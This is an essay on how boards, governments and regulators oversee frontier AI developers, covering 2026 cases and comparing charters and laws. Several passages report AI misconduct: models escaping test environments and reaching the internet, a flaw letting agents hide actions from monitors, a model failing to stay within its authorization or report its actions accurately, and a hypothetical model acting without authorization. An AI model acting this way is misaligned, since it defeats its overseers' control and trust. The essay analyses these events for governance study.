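The firings may matter more to the committee than the letter did. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. Two of the three had been investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI alleged another breach of trust, which the researchers had not mentioned.

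Outsiders can't determine who is right. But an overseer inside a company, like the nursing home inspectors, depends on staff who are willing to report bad news, and the researchers warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Even a justified firing could make employees afraid to speak if they can't see the evidence for it.

By November, OpenAI was describing the committee's role in loose terms. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and then to the public. The company's decisions "may be" reviewed with an internal advisory group and overseen by the committee. This could mean that the committee sees only some of them, or it could be cautious legal wording for a routine step. The post gives no example of the committee changing a decision.

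### Washington takes two Anthropic models offline

The federal government could review a model without being invited to. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive covering its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Stan (2026) writes in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this appeared to be the first time the federal government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

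The government cited national security and was concerned about a reported jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. The company complied with the order but called it disproportionate, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt the release of all frontier models.

The directive left Americans free to use both models and barred only foreign nationals who had no license, including some of Anthropic's own employees. But Anthropic had no reliable way to tell in real time which users were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off for everyone.

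A rule that looks like a conditional approval can work as a veto if the developer cannot comply in part. If Anthropic had already been able to verify who its customers were, the government could have used the milder tool it had written down, and American customers could have kept their access. Overseers who want to restrict a model to certain users or uses need to make sure that developers build the necessary controls before an emergency.

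On June 26, two weeks after its all-or-nothing directive, the government gave partial permission, and on June 30 it lifted the restrictions, with commitments from Anthropic. Officials had started with the harshest measure and then relaxed it, much like the regulators who used an inverted pyramid for energy rules.

This order of events gave the government a strong bargaining position. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the side that would suffer more without a deal has to offer more. Anthropic lost sales every day the models were off, while the government lost almost nothing by waiting, so the government could hold out for commitments that the company might have refused on June 11. This imbalance also lets an overseer extract promises largely unrelated to the original fault. Whether that happened here depends on how strong a response the jailbreak justified, which Anthropic and the government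 never agreed on.

The directive probably also gave weight to the administration's request that June for a staggered release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI did release in stages. This resembles Braithwaite's "benign big gun", except that the power had recently been used.

It is hard to know how much of OpenAI's caution was due to the threat. OpenAI might have staged the release anyway, for example to watch how early customers used the model, and it had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the administration. Attributing the staged release to the directive would require evidence that OpenAI had planned a wider launch and changed its plans after June 12.

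Anthropic's later conduct suggests that it objected more to how the government used the power than to the power itself. It told California's governor that courts should be able to block dangerous models. A court would usually have to hear both sides, which takes time. In June, Anthropic had to comply before it could argue its case. Requiring compliance first allows faster action against a real danger, but it is a serious injustice if the danger isn't real.

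### OpenAI's managers hold back their own models

OpenAI slowed its own work twice that summer and autumn, then declined to release a finished model. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment.

The second pause began on September 20, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

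OpenAI's pause was a delay until a test was passed, but the company set and marked the test itself. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network and resumed training on October 1, eleven days after it had stopped.

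OpenAI says a short delay led to real repairs, but nobody has measured how much they reduced the risk. Outsiders learned on October 23 that training had resumed three weeks earlier.

Independent checking also lagged. The day before that announcement, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the groups it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. An overseer with binding power to delay training could have required that check before training restarted.

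The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra came on September 28, during the second pause. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and accurately telling users what it had done. CBS News reported that the model was less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks, and that Jain described a trade-off between persistence and obedience. An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News attributed the decision to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had raised.

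Jain is a manager, not an overseer. The previous head of safety systems left in July, during a reorganization that merged the safety teams with research, and Jain became interim head, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026). The merger may have brought safety staff closer to the people who knew what was wrong with the model, but it also means the public explanation came from inside the organization that builds the models.

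No public account describes the safety committee, either board or a government ordering any of these decisions. In its November 18 post, OpenAI describes them as its own and still lists GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it is holding back. Given how the committee works, it could have made a private request that nobody has mentioned. The evidence so far is consistent with OpenAI having restrained itself, whether or not it feared a veto.

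Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra did less harm to OpenAI than it would have done to a company with nothing else to sell, though the timing was awkward, one day before OpenAI's annual conference for developers. Customers missed an improvement but kept the product they had. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had released the original GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and that a spokesperson said more models were coming soon.

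Withholding the model may also have helped the company argue that it could be trusted. AI executives were due at the White House the next day, and Altman had already endorsed calls for the industry to slow down. The safety concern may still have been sincere, but the pause could have been worthwhile even to managers who cared mainly about the business.

OpenAI gave outsiders a larger role in November, when it signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is to put six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so.

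In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge, which Mowshowitz reads as a promise of the same access that employees have. The assessors can't delay anything, but a bad finding from them would make it embarrassing for OpenAI to go ahead. It would also make an overseer's later decision to block a model much easier to defend; the directors of 2023 had no such finding to cite.

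### Who paid for each decision

The cost of use fell on different people in each case, and so did the ability to do something about it.

| Decision | Who made it | Who bore most of the cost | What they could do about it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of Altman, 2023 | Four directors | Staff, investors and the directors themselves | Force the directors out | Less than a week |
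| Two requests for delay | Safety committee | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Federal government | Anthropic and its customers | Object, negotiate or sue | 18 days |
| Training pause, September 2026 | OpenAI's managers | OpenAI | Managers could end it themselves | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, September 2026 | OpenAI's managers | OpenAI and would-be customers | Managers could end it themselves | Still in force on November 18 |

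In these cases, the power to retaliate explains more than the size of the loss. The directive removed two leading products from the market with no notice, yet officials used it within three days of Fable 5's launch. The losses fell almost entirely on people other than the officials. The directors who fired Altman used their power too, but the people who stood to lose could threaten to leave, and the directors could not counter that threat. Similarly, players in the laboratory games punished each other much less once the victims could strike back.

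OpenAI's managers are a partial exception, because they accepted losses that fell on their own company. Unlike an overseer, they could choose when to pause, keep the pause short and decide when the fault was fixed. Some of their staff also wanted them to slow down. Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the government to pace AI development, and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of the employees at leading AI companies. That is a small minority, and signing a petition is easier than giving up a launch. Still, researchers helped to stop a release in 2026, whereas almost the whole staff had opposed the board in 2023.

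The change in mood makes the cases harder to compare. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had broken into real companies, and politicians of both parties were calling for limits. A board that blocked a model then might have found many more allies than the directors did in 2023, even with the same powers. The government also differs from a board because it is free from retaliation, can enforce its orders through the courts, and doesn't need Anthropic's staff to keep working for it.

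An overseer that bears little or none of the loss from a block has the opposite problem from a frightened board, because it will block too readily. In the earlier example with invented numbers, blocking a model caused total losses of 1,000, and blocking made sense only when the chance of harm was above 20%. Suppose an official feels just 100 of that loss, because the rest falls on a company and its customers. He will block at anything above 2%. At a 10% risk, the block makes the public 500 worse off on average, and he would still think he had done well. Anthropic was complaining about this kind of error when it called the directive disproportionate, though it would have had a motive to say so even if the directive was justified.

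In principle, boards and governments need different remedies. A board needs protection from removal and a way to share the blame, such as an outside finding or a rule that applies automatically. A government needs a reason to notice the harm its orders cause, such as a deadline after which it must justify the order to a court. Milder tools help boards because they provoke less anger, and help governments because they leave less excuse for switching off a whole model over a fault in part of it.

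These four cases probably exaggerate how often overseers use drastic powers compared with mild ones. Firings and shutdowns quickly make the news, but the committee's requests for delay became public only because somebody sued. Other developers could have had conditions, fixes and postponements that never became public.

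## Charters and laws compared: conditional approvals, required fixes, delays and public reports

Overseers can impose conditions and delays in private, but many of the documents that set out their powers are public. Readers can therefore check whether an overseer had a milder tool available when it decided against a veto.

| Overseer | Conditional approval | Required fix | Delay | Public report | Drastic power |
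|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | No stated right | Halt a release |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | No | No | No stated right | Elect and remove directors; refuse certain risk reports |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Yes, if the developer offers commitments | Yes | Can restrict availability | Not in Article 93 | Have a model withdrawn or recalled |
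| Illinois, under SB 315 | No | Auditors can only recommend | No | Auditors write it, the developer redacts it | None |
| Meta's Oversight Board | No | Only for individual posts | No | Yes | None over AI models |

A "yes" means that the overseer can insist. Most of these bodies can also give advice, which the developer is free to ignore.

### OpenAI's committee has the powers but no timetable

OpenAI's committee already has most of the tools that reformers want. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, it can require the company to reduce a risk or to halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. A contract promised in the memorandum would also give the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's safety and security decisions. If the business needs the committee's approval, the committee can stop a release by withholding its vote.

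The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same powers. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The main change is that OpenAI must now give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and it can't end the memorandum without his agreement. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions to the two states and called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, though the group still thought the restructuring went against the charity's mission.

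The committee's only known interventions are two requests for delay. A lack of milder powers can't be the reason it hasn't done more.

Neither state's agreement sets a deadline for repairs or a consequence for missing one, and neither gives the committee a right to publish its findings. If managers ignored an order to fix something, the committee would have no option short of halting the release.

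The committee also needs people who can check what managers tell it. Kolter may attend all the business's board meetings and must receive any safety information its directors get, but directors see only what managers choose to show them. Another clause in the California memorandum may be more useful, because it requires the business to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its models, research and employees free of charge. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. Since the committee belongs to the nonprofit, it could use this clause to borrow engineers for its own tests. They would still depend on the company for promotion, so outside testers would be better for the most contentious findings.

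The nonprofit board's second drastic power is to appoint and remove the directors of the business. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who opposed the restructuring, pointed out in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that the two boards had the same members at the time, except for Kolter, so the directors would mostly have been removing themselves.

### Anthropic's trust can change directors and little else

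Anthropic's trust can give advice and has power over board seats, but it has almost no powers in between. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, only through the directors it chooses.

Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. But the trust may not fully control that majority. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors and nominates a fourth, whom nobody can appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, will sit on that committee. If both accounts are right, trustees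 who wanted a new chief executive would need four votes but could choose only three of the directors casting them, and would have to persuade someone to get the fourth.

The trust's lesser rights concern information. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped to design the trust as the company's outside lawyers, describe these rights in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees get advance notice of some major board decisions and can request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets or to avoid an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit. These rights help the trustees give good advice in time, but the company doesn't have to follow that advice.

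Their only direct veto, the joint approval of risk reports that rely heavily on what rival models can already do, is also all-or-nothing.

The gap is partly deliberate. Anthropic designed the trust for extreme events and did not expect it to intervene in day-to-day decisions. A serious but repairable fault in a model falls between the two, and that is when an overseer would most want to require a fix or a short delay.

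Trustees could also lose their power by using it in a way that stockholders hated. Morley and his co-authors described what they call a failsafe, which lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The majority required grows over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which predates the stock-market filing, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The seven founders now hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so any such majority would probably have to include them. That protects the trust from outside investors as long as the trustees don't quarrel with the founders.

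Without any new powers, trustees could tell directors which actions would make them lose their seats, such as voting to release a model that had failed a named safety test. The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If Anthropic wanted an overseer that could order fixes and delays, that committee would be the natural place to start.

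### A pledge that the company could withdraw

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, replacing a pledge to pause with roadmaps for safety work and reports on risk.

The argument for the change is that if one developer pauses while its rivals continue, the pause achieves little and the most careful company loses customers and influence.

The case against withdrawing a promise to pause because rivals are close is that the promise matters only when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage. A developer with no close rival loses little by pausing, so it could do so without having promised to. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, raised a similar concern about Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit with public benefit. HeadTopics reports her view that the real test will come when public benefit is costly.

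Both arguments have some force, but the pledge was also a weak commitment because nobody stood to collect anything from Anthropic if the company withdrew it. The house buyer in Schelling's example could make his offer believable because a third party would collect $5,000 if he broke his word. Roadmaps and risk reports are also weak commitments if managers can revise them whenever they like, though outsiders can at least quote a published report when the company changes its mind.

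### European requests backed by fines

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a fuller set of powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it may ask a developer to comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission's "requests" under this article are effectively orders, because Article 101 allows it to fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion. By contrast, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, the company had to guess the consequences of refusing.

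Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case, much as it accepts commitments in merger cases. But companies can't complete a large merger until the Commission clears it, whereas Article 93 doesn't require developers to wait for approval before releasing a model. The Commission usually has to act after customers have started to rely on the model, when a restriction harms them most.

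Read literally, Article 93 makes it harder for the Commission to request a fix than to request a withdrawal. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern." To restrict or withdraw the model, it need only meet a general test of what is necessary and appropriate. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for the harsher measure, but anyone drafting a charter for an AI company should explicitly let the overseer use milder tools on weaker evidence. This follows Teichman's account of lesser offenses in criminal law.

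The Commission is well placed to gather evidence because it can demand documents under Article 91 and test models under Article 92. According to a recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, it can bring in independent experts for the tests. The recital also gives developers procedural rights, so they should normally have a chance to respond first, a chance Anthropic did not have in June 2026.

The article sets no time limit for the structured dialogue. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an agreement they never delivered, and officials in Brussels could delay action in the same way.

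### Illinois requires an audit of the developer's own promises

Illinois's law, SB 315, focuses on reporting. It is the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require an independent yearly audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it from January 2028. Each year they must hire an auditor who has no financial interest in the company and whose pay doesn't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all material reasonably needed and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it fell short and how it could improve.

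The auditor can't issue orders. The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the auditor's report within 30 days, with trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security removed. It must explain what kind of material it removed and why. This gives the auditor less power than a right to publish would, because the developer makes the final edits and the attorney general also receives a redacted copy. Still, the developer can't suppress an unfavorable audit altogether, and OpenAI's committee has no comparable way to make its findings public.

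A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $3 million every 24 minutes. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably trouble a large developer more than the penalty.

One clause in the Illinois law resembles a licensing requirement, but it gives the state no practical power over a release. From January 2027, large developers may not build, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement. The stated penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees the developer owes. A developer would comply because filing is easy.

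The audit also measures each developer against standards that the developer wrote. The law firm Akerman compares this approach to securities law because it doesn't, on its face, let the state decide which models are good or bad. A company that promises little can pass easily. If the law had been in force at the time, Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause, provided it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The prospect of a penalty may even lead developers to write vaguer frameworks. But if a pledge stays in the framework, an independent auditor will check every year whether the developer has kept it, which neither California nor New York requires.

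The law may help other overseers more than it helps the state. It bars developers from punishing safety staff who, with reasonable cause, report a substantial danger or a violation to the authorities or to someone in the company with the power to correct it. Developers must also pass staff complaints to their directors every quarter. A committee that depends on managers for information could learn a good deal from those complaints.

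### Voluntary pledges and a content board

The pledges of September 2026 to embed outside evaluators don't give anyone the power to require a fix or a delay. OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research goes a little further by giving Apollo a contractual right to publish unfavorable findings. The White House accord that month is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law.

Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, its policy recommendations are advisory, and it publishes both. An AI safety committee could similarly issue binding decisions on particular models and public recommendations on how the company tests them. When a committee can publish its advice, managers who reject it have to explain themselves to people outside the committee.

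### How the four tools differ

| Tool | Cost to the overseer | Pressure on the developer | Information needed | Can the overseer undo it? | Usual way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional approval | Low at first, high if it must end access later | Moderate, since the developer is already earning money | Whether the developer is meeting the conditions, week by week | Yes | Nobody enforces the condition |
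| Required fix | Low, apart from the work of checking | Low unless something happens when the deadline passes | What is wrong and whether the repair works | Yes | The developer improves its test score but not the model |
| Delay | Moderate, because customers and staff notice | High just before a launch, low otherwise | Whether the model has passed a test | Yes, but the developer can't recover the time | The delay ends with nothing repaired, or never ends |
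| Public report | Low to write, unpredictable afterward | Depends on who reads it | Enough to withstand a public challenge | No | The developer redacts the important part, or nobody reacts |

The information column can help an overseer choose which tool to use first. An overseer that knows a model has failed a test, but not why, can't sensibly order a particular repair. It can order a delay, because it needs only a test result to decide when the delay should end. Conditional approvals require the most from an overseer over time, even though they look mild. The American committee that reviews foreign investment, for example, visits only a small share of the companies whose conditions it monitors.

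Of the four tools, a public report is the only one an overseer can't take back. If a report wrongly accuses a developer, the correction will reach fewer people than the accusation did. Overseers therefore have a reason to publish test results and missed deadlines, which anyone can check, more readily than opinions about managers' motives.

A two-week delay puts far more pressure on a developer the day before a launch than in a quiet month. The overseer can apply this extra pressure only if it receives the test results before the launch, and managers who dislike delays have a reason to send them late. A charter can remove that reason by starting any review period on the day the results arrive.

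### One failed test under two charters

A hypothetical release shows how these tools might fit together. A developer has built a model that carries out long tasks on customers' computers. In 40 of 1,000 test tasks, the model does something its user has not authorized, such as opening an account it was told to leave alone. The company's limit is 10 such tasks per 1,000. The loss figures below use the same units as the earlier committee example, which counted a serious harm as a loss of 5,000 and a refusal as a loss of 1,000.

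Under the first charter, the committee can only approve or refuse. It thinks a general release has a 12% chance of causing serious harm, which makes the expected loss 600. That is less than the 1,000 it would lose by refusing, so it approves the model. The developer expected this, so it made no repairs.

The second charter sets out a series of steps. If the model passes a retest at any of them, the developer may release it to everyone.

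| Day | Step | If the committee does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 200 vetted customers get access for 30 days, and the committee orders a fix | Nobody gets access |
| 30 | First retest, on new tasks | The vetted customers lose access |
| 44 | Second retest, after a 14-day delay | The model stays off the market |
| 58 | Third retest, after the only renewal of the delay | Refusal takes effect |

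If the developer breaches a condition, for instance by selling access to unvetted customers, the committee publishes the facts and refuses the release without waiting for day 58.

Suppose that 60% of models with this fault pass the first retest, another 20% pass the second and another 10% pass the third. The committee refuses the remaining 10%. The trial with vetted customers has an expected loss of 80, made up of 50 from a 1% chance of serious harm and 30 from the restricted launch. Each delay adds a loss of 50, and a repaired model still has a 2% chance of serious harm, which is an expected loss of 100.

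| Source of loss | Calculation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with vetted customers | 80 for every model | 80 |
| First delay | 50 for 40% of models | 20 |
| Second delay | 50 for 20% of models | 10 |
| Remaining risk after a repair | 100 for 90% of models | 90 |
| Refusal | 1,000 for 10% of models | 100 |
| Total | | 300 |

The second charter halves the expected loss, from 600 to 300. It also leads to more refusals. The committee with milder tools refuses one in ten models like this one, while the committee that could only approve or refuse would have approved them all.

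The result depends on whether the developer can repair the fault. If nobody knows how, every model fails all three retests and the committee refuses it after a trial and two delays, which brings the total loss to 1,180. Approving the model at the start would have lost 600. If the chance of success is the same at each retest, the second charter is better only when that chance is above about 27%. A committee that suspects a fault has no known cure should therefore decide early whether to accept the risk.

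### Deadlines, automatic expiry and written triggers

On day 58 the committee faces the same choice it would have faced under the first charter. The model has failed three retests and still carries a 12% risk, so releasing it would lose 600 and refusing would lose 1,000. If the members are free to choose, they will approve the release.

A developer that expects the committee to give in has less reason to make repairs. If its chance of passing each retest falls to 20%, about half of these models will reach the last day unrepaired, and the committee will release them. The expected loss then rises from 300 to about 508, which is not much better than the 600 under the first charter. Most of the graduated charter's benefit therefore comes from the threat of a refusal that the committee would rather not carry out.

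A written trigger can make the threat of refusal believable. The charter could end the process after a third failed retest and let the committee make an exception only with the consent of someone else, such as the attorney general. The trigger should depend on something people can count, such as whether more than 200 customers received access. If it depends on whether access was "responsible", managers and committee members who both want to avoid a refusal can argue about it for weeks.

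Triggers can also stop the committee from starting with too mild a measure. In the earlier example, a developer that knew it would face only a delay skipped a repair it would have made to avoid a block. To prevent this, the charter might require the committee to immediately refuse any model with more than 100 failures until the developer repairs it, so the developer of a very unsafe model couldn't count on a 30-day trial.

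Permissions and delays should expire in different ways. When the 30-day trial ends, access should stop unless somebody extends it, because members reluctant to cut off customers may otherwise let the trial run on. The FDA had this problem with drugs that stayed on sale years after their confirmatory trials were due. A delay should not end in automatic release, because the developer could then just wait for it to run out. Under the second charter, the end of the delay triggers a decision, which is a refusal unless the model has passed.

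Developers also need the committee to meet deadlines, because it can turn a 14-day delay into a veto, without having to defend one, by never arranging a retest. The charter could require results within five days of the developer's submission and let vetted customers keep their access while the results are late. This would also discourage the committee from imposing more conditions than it has the staff to check.

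Limiting the trial to 200 vetted customers who all know the end date keeps down the cost of refusing the model on day 58. If thousands of businesses had rebuilt their work around the model during the trial, refusing it would cost far more than 1,000, and everyone would know it.

OpenAI's committee could probably adopt most of this schedule under its existing authority to require mitigation. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would approve its safety framework, which would have clearly defined success criteria for launches, so the members could insist that the framework include deadlines and triggers. To get the right to publish, they would need the company's agreement or a change to the charter. Anthropic's trustees couldn't impose any of the steps themselves and would have to rely on the directors they had chosen.

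### Why published weights leave no room for later conditions

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. If it publishes the weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model after day 30, and when the model fails its retest on day 44, it is already on thousands of machines. The developer could release a repaired version, but people who liked the faulty one would not have to switch. The Commission's power to request a recall has the same limit.

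Sending the weights only to vetted customers wouldn't solve the problem, because one leak would be enough to defeat the restriction. Suppose each of the 200 customers has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking the weights during the trial. The chance of at least one leak is then about 18%.

An overseer has to decide whether a model's weights can be published separately from whether the model can be released, because once the weights are public, it can't change what other people do with the model. It can let the developer run the trial, repairs and retests on the developer's own computers, where the developer can still end access, and consider publication of the weights only after the model has passed. The overseer has to set any conditions before it approves publication. Afterward, it can still issue a critical report or penalize the developer.
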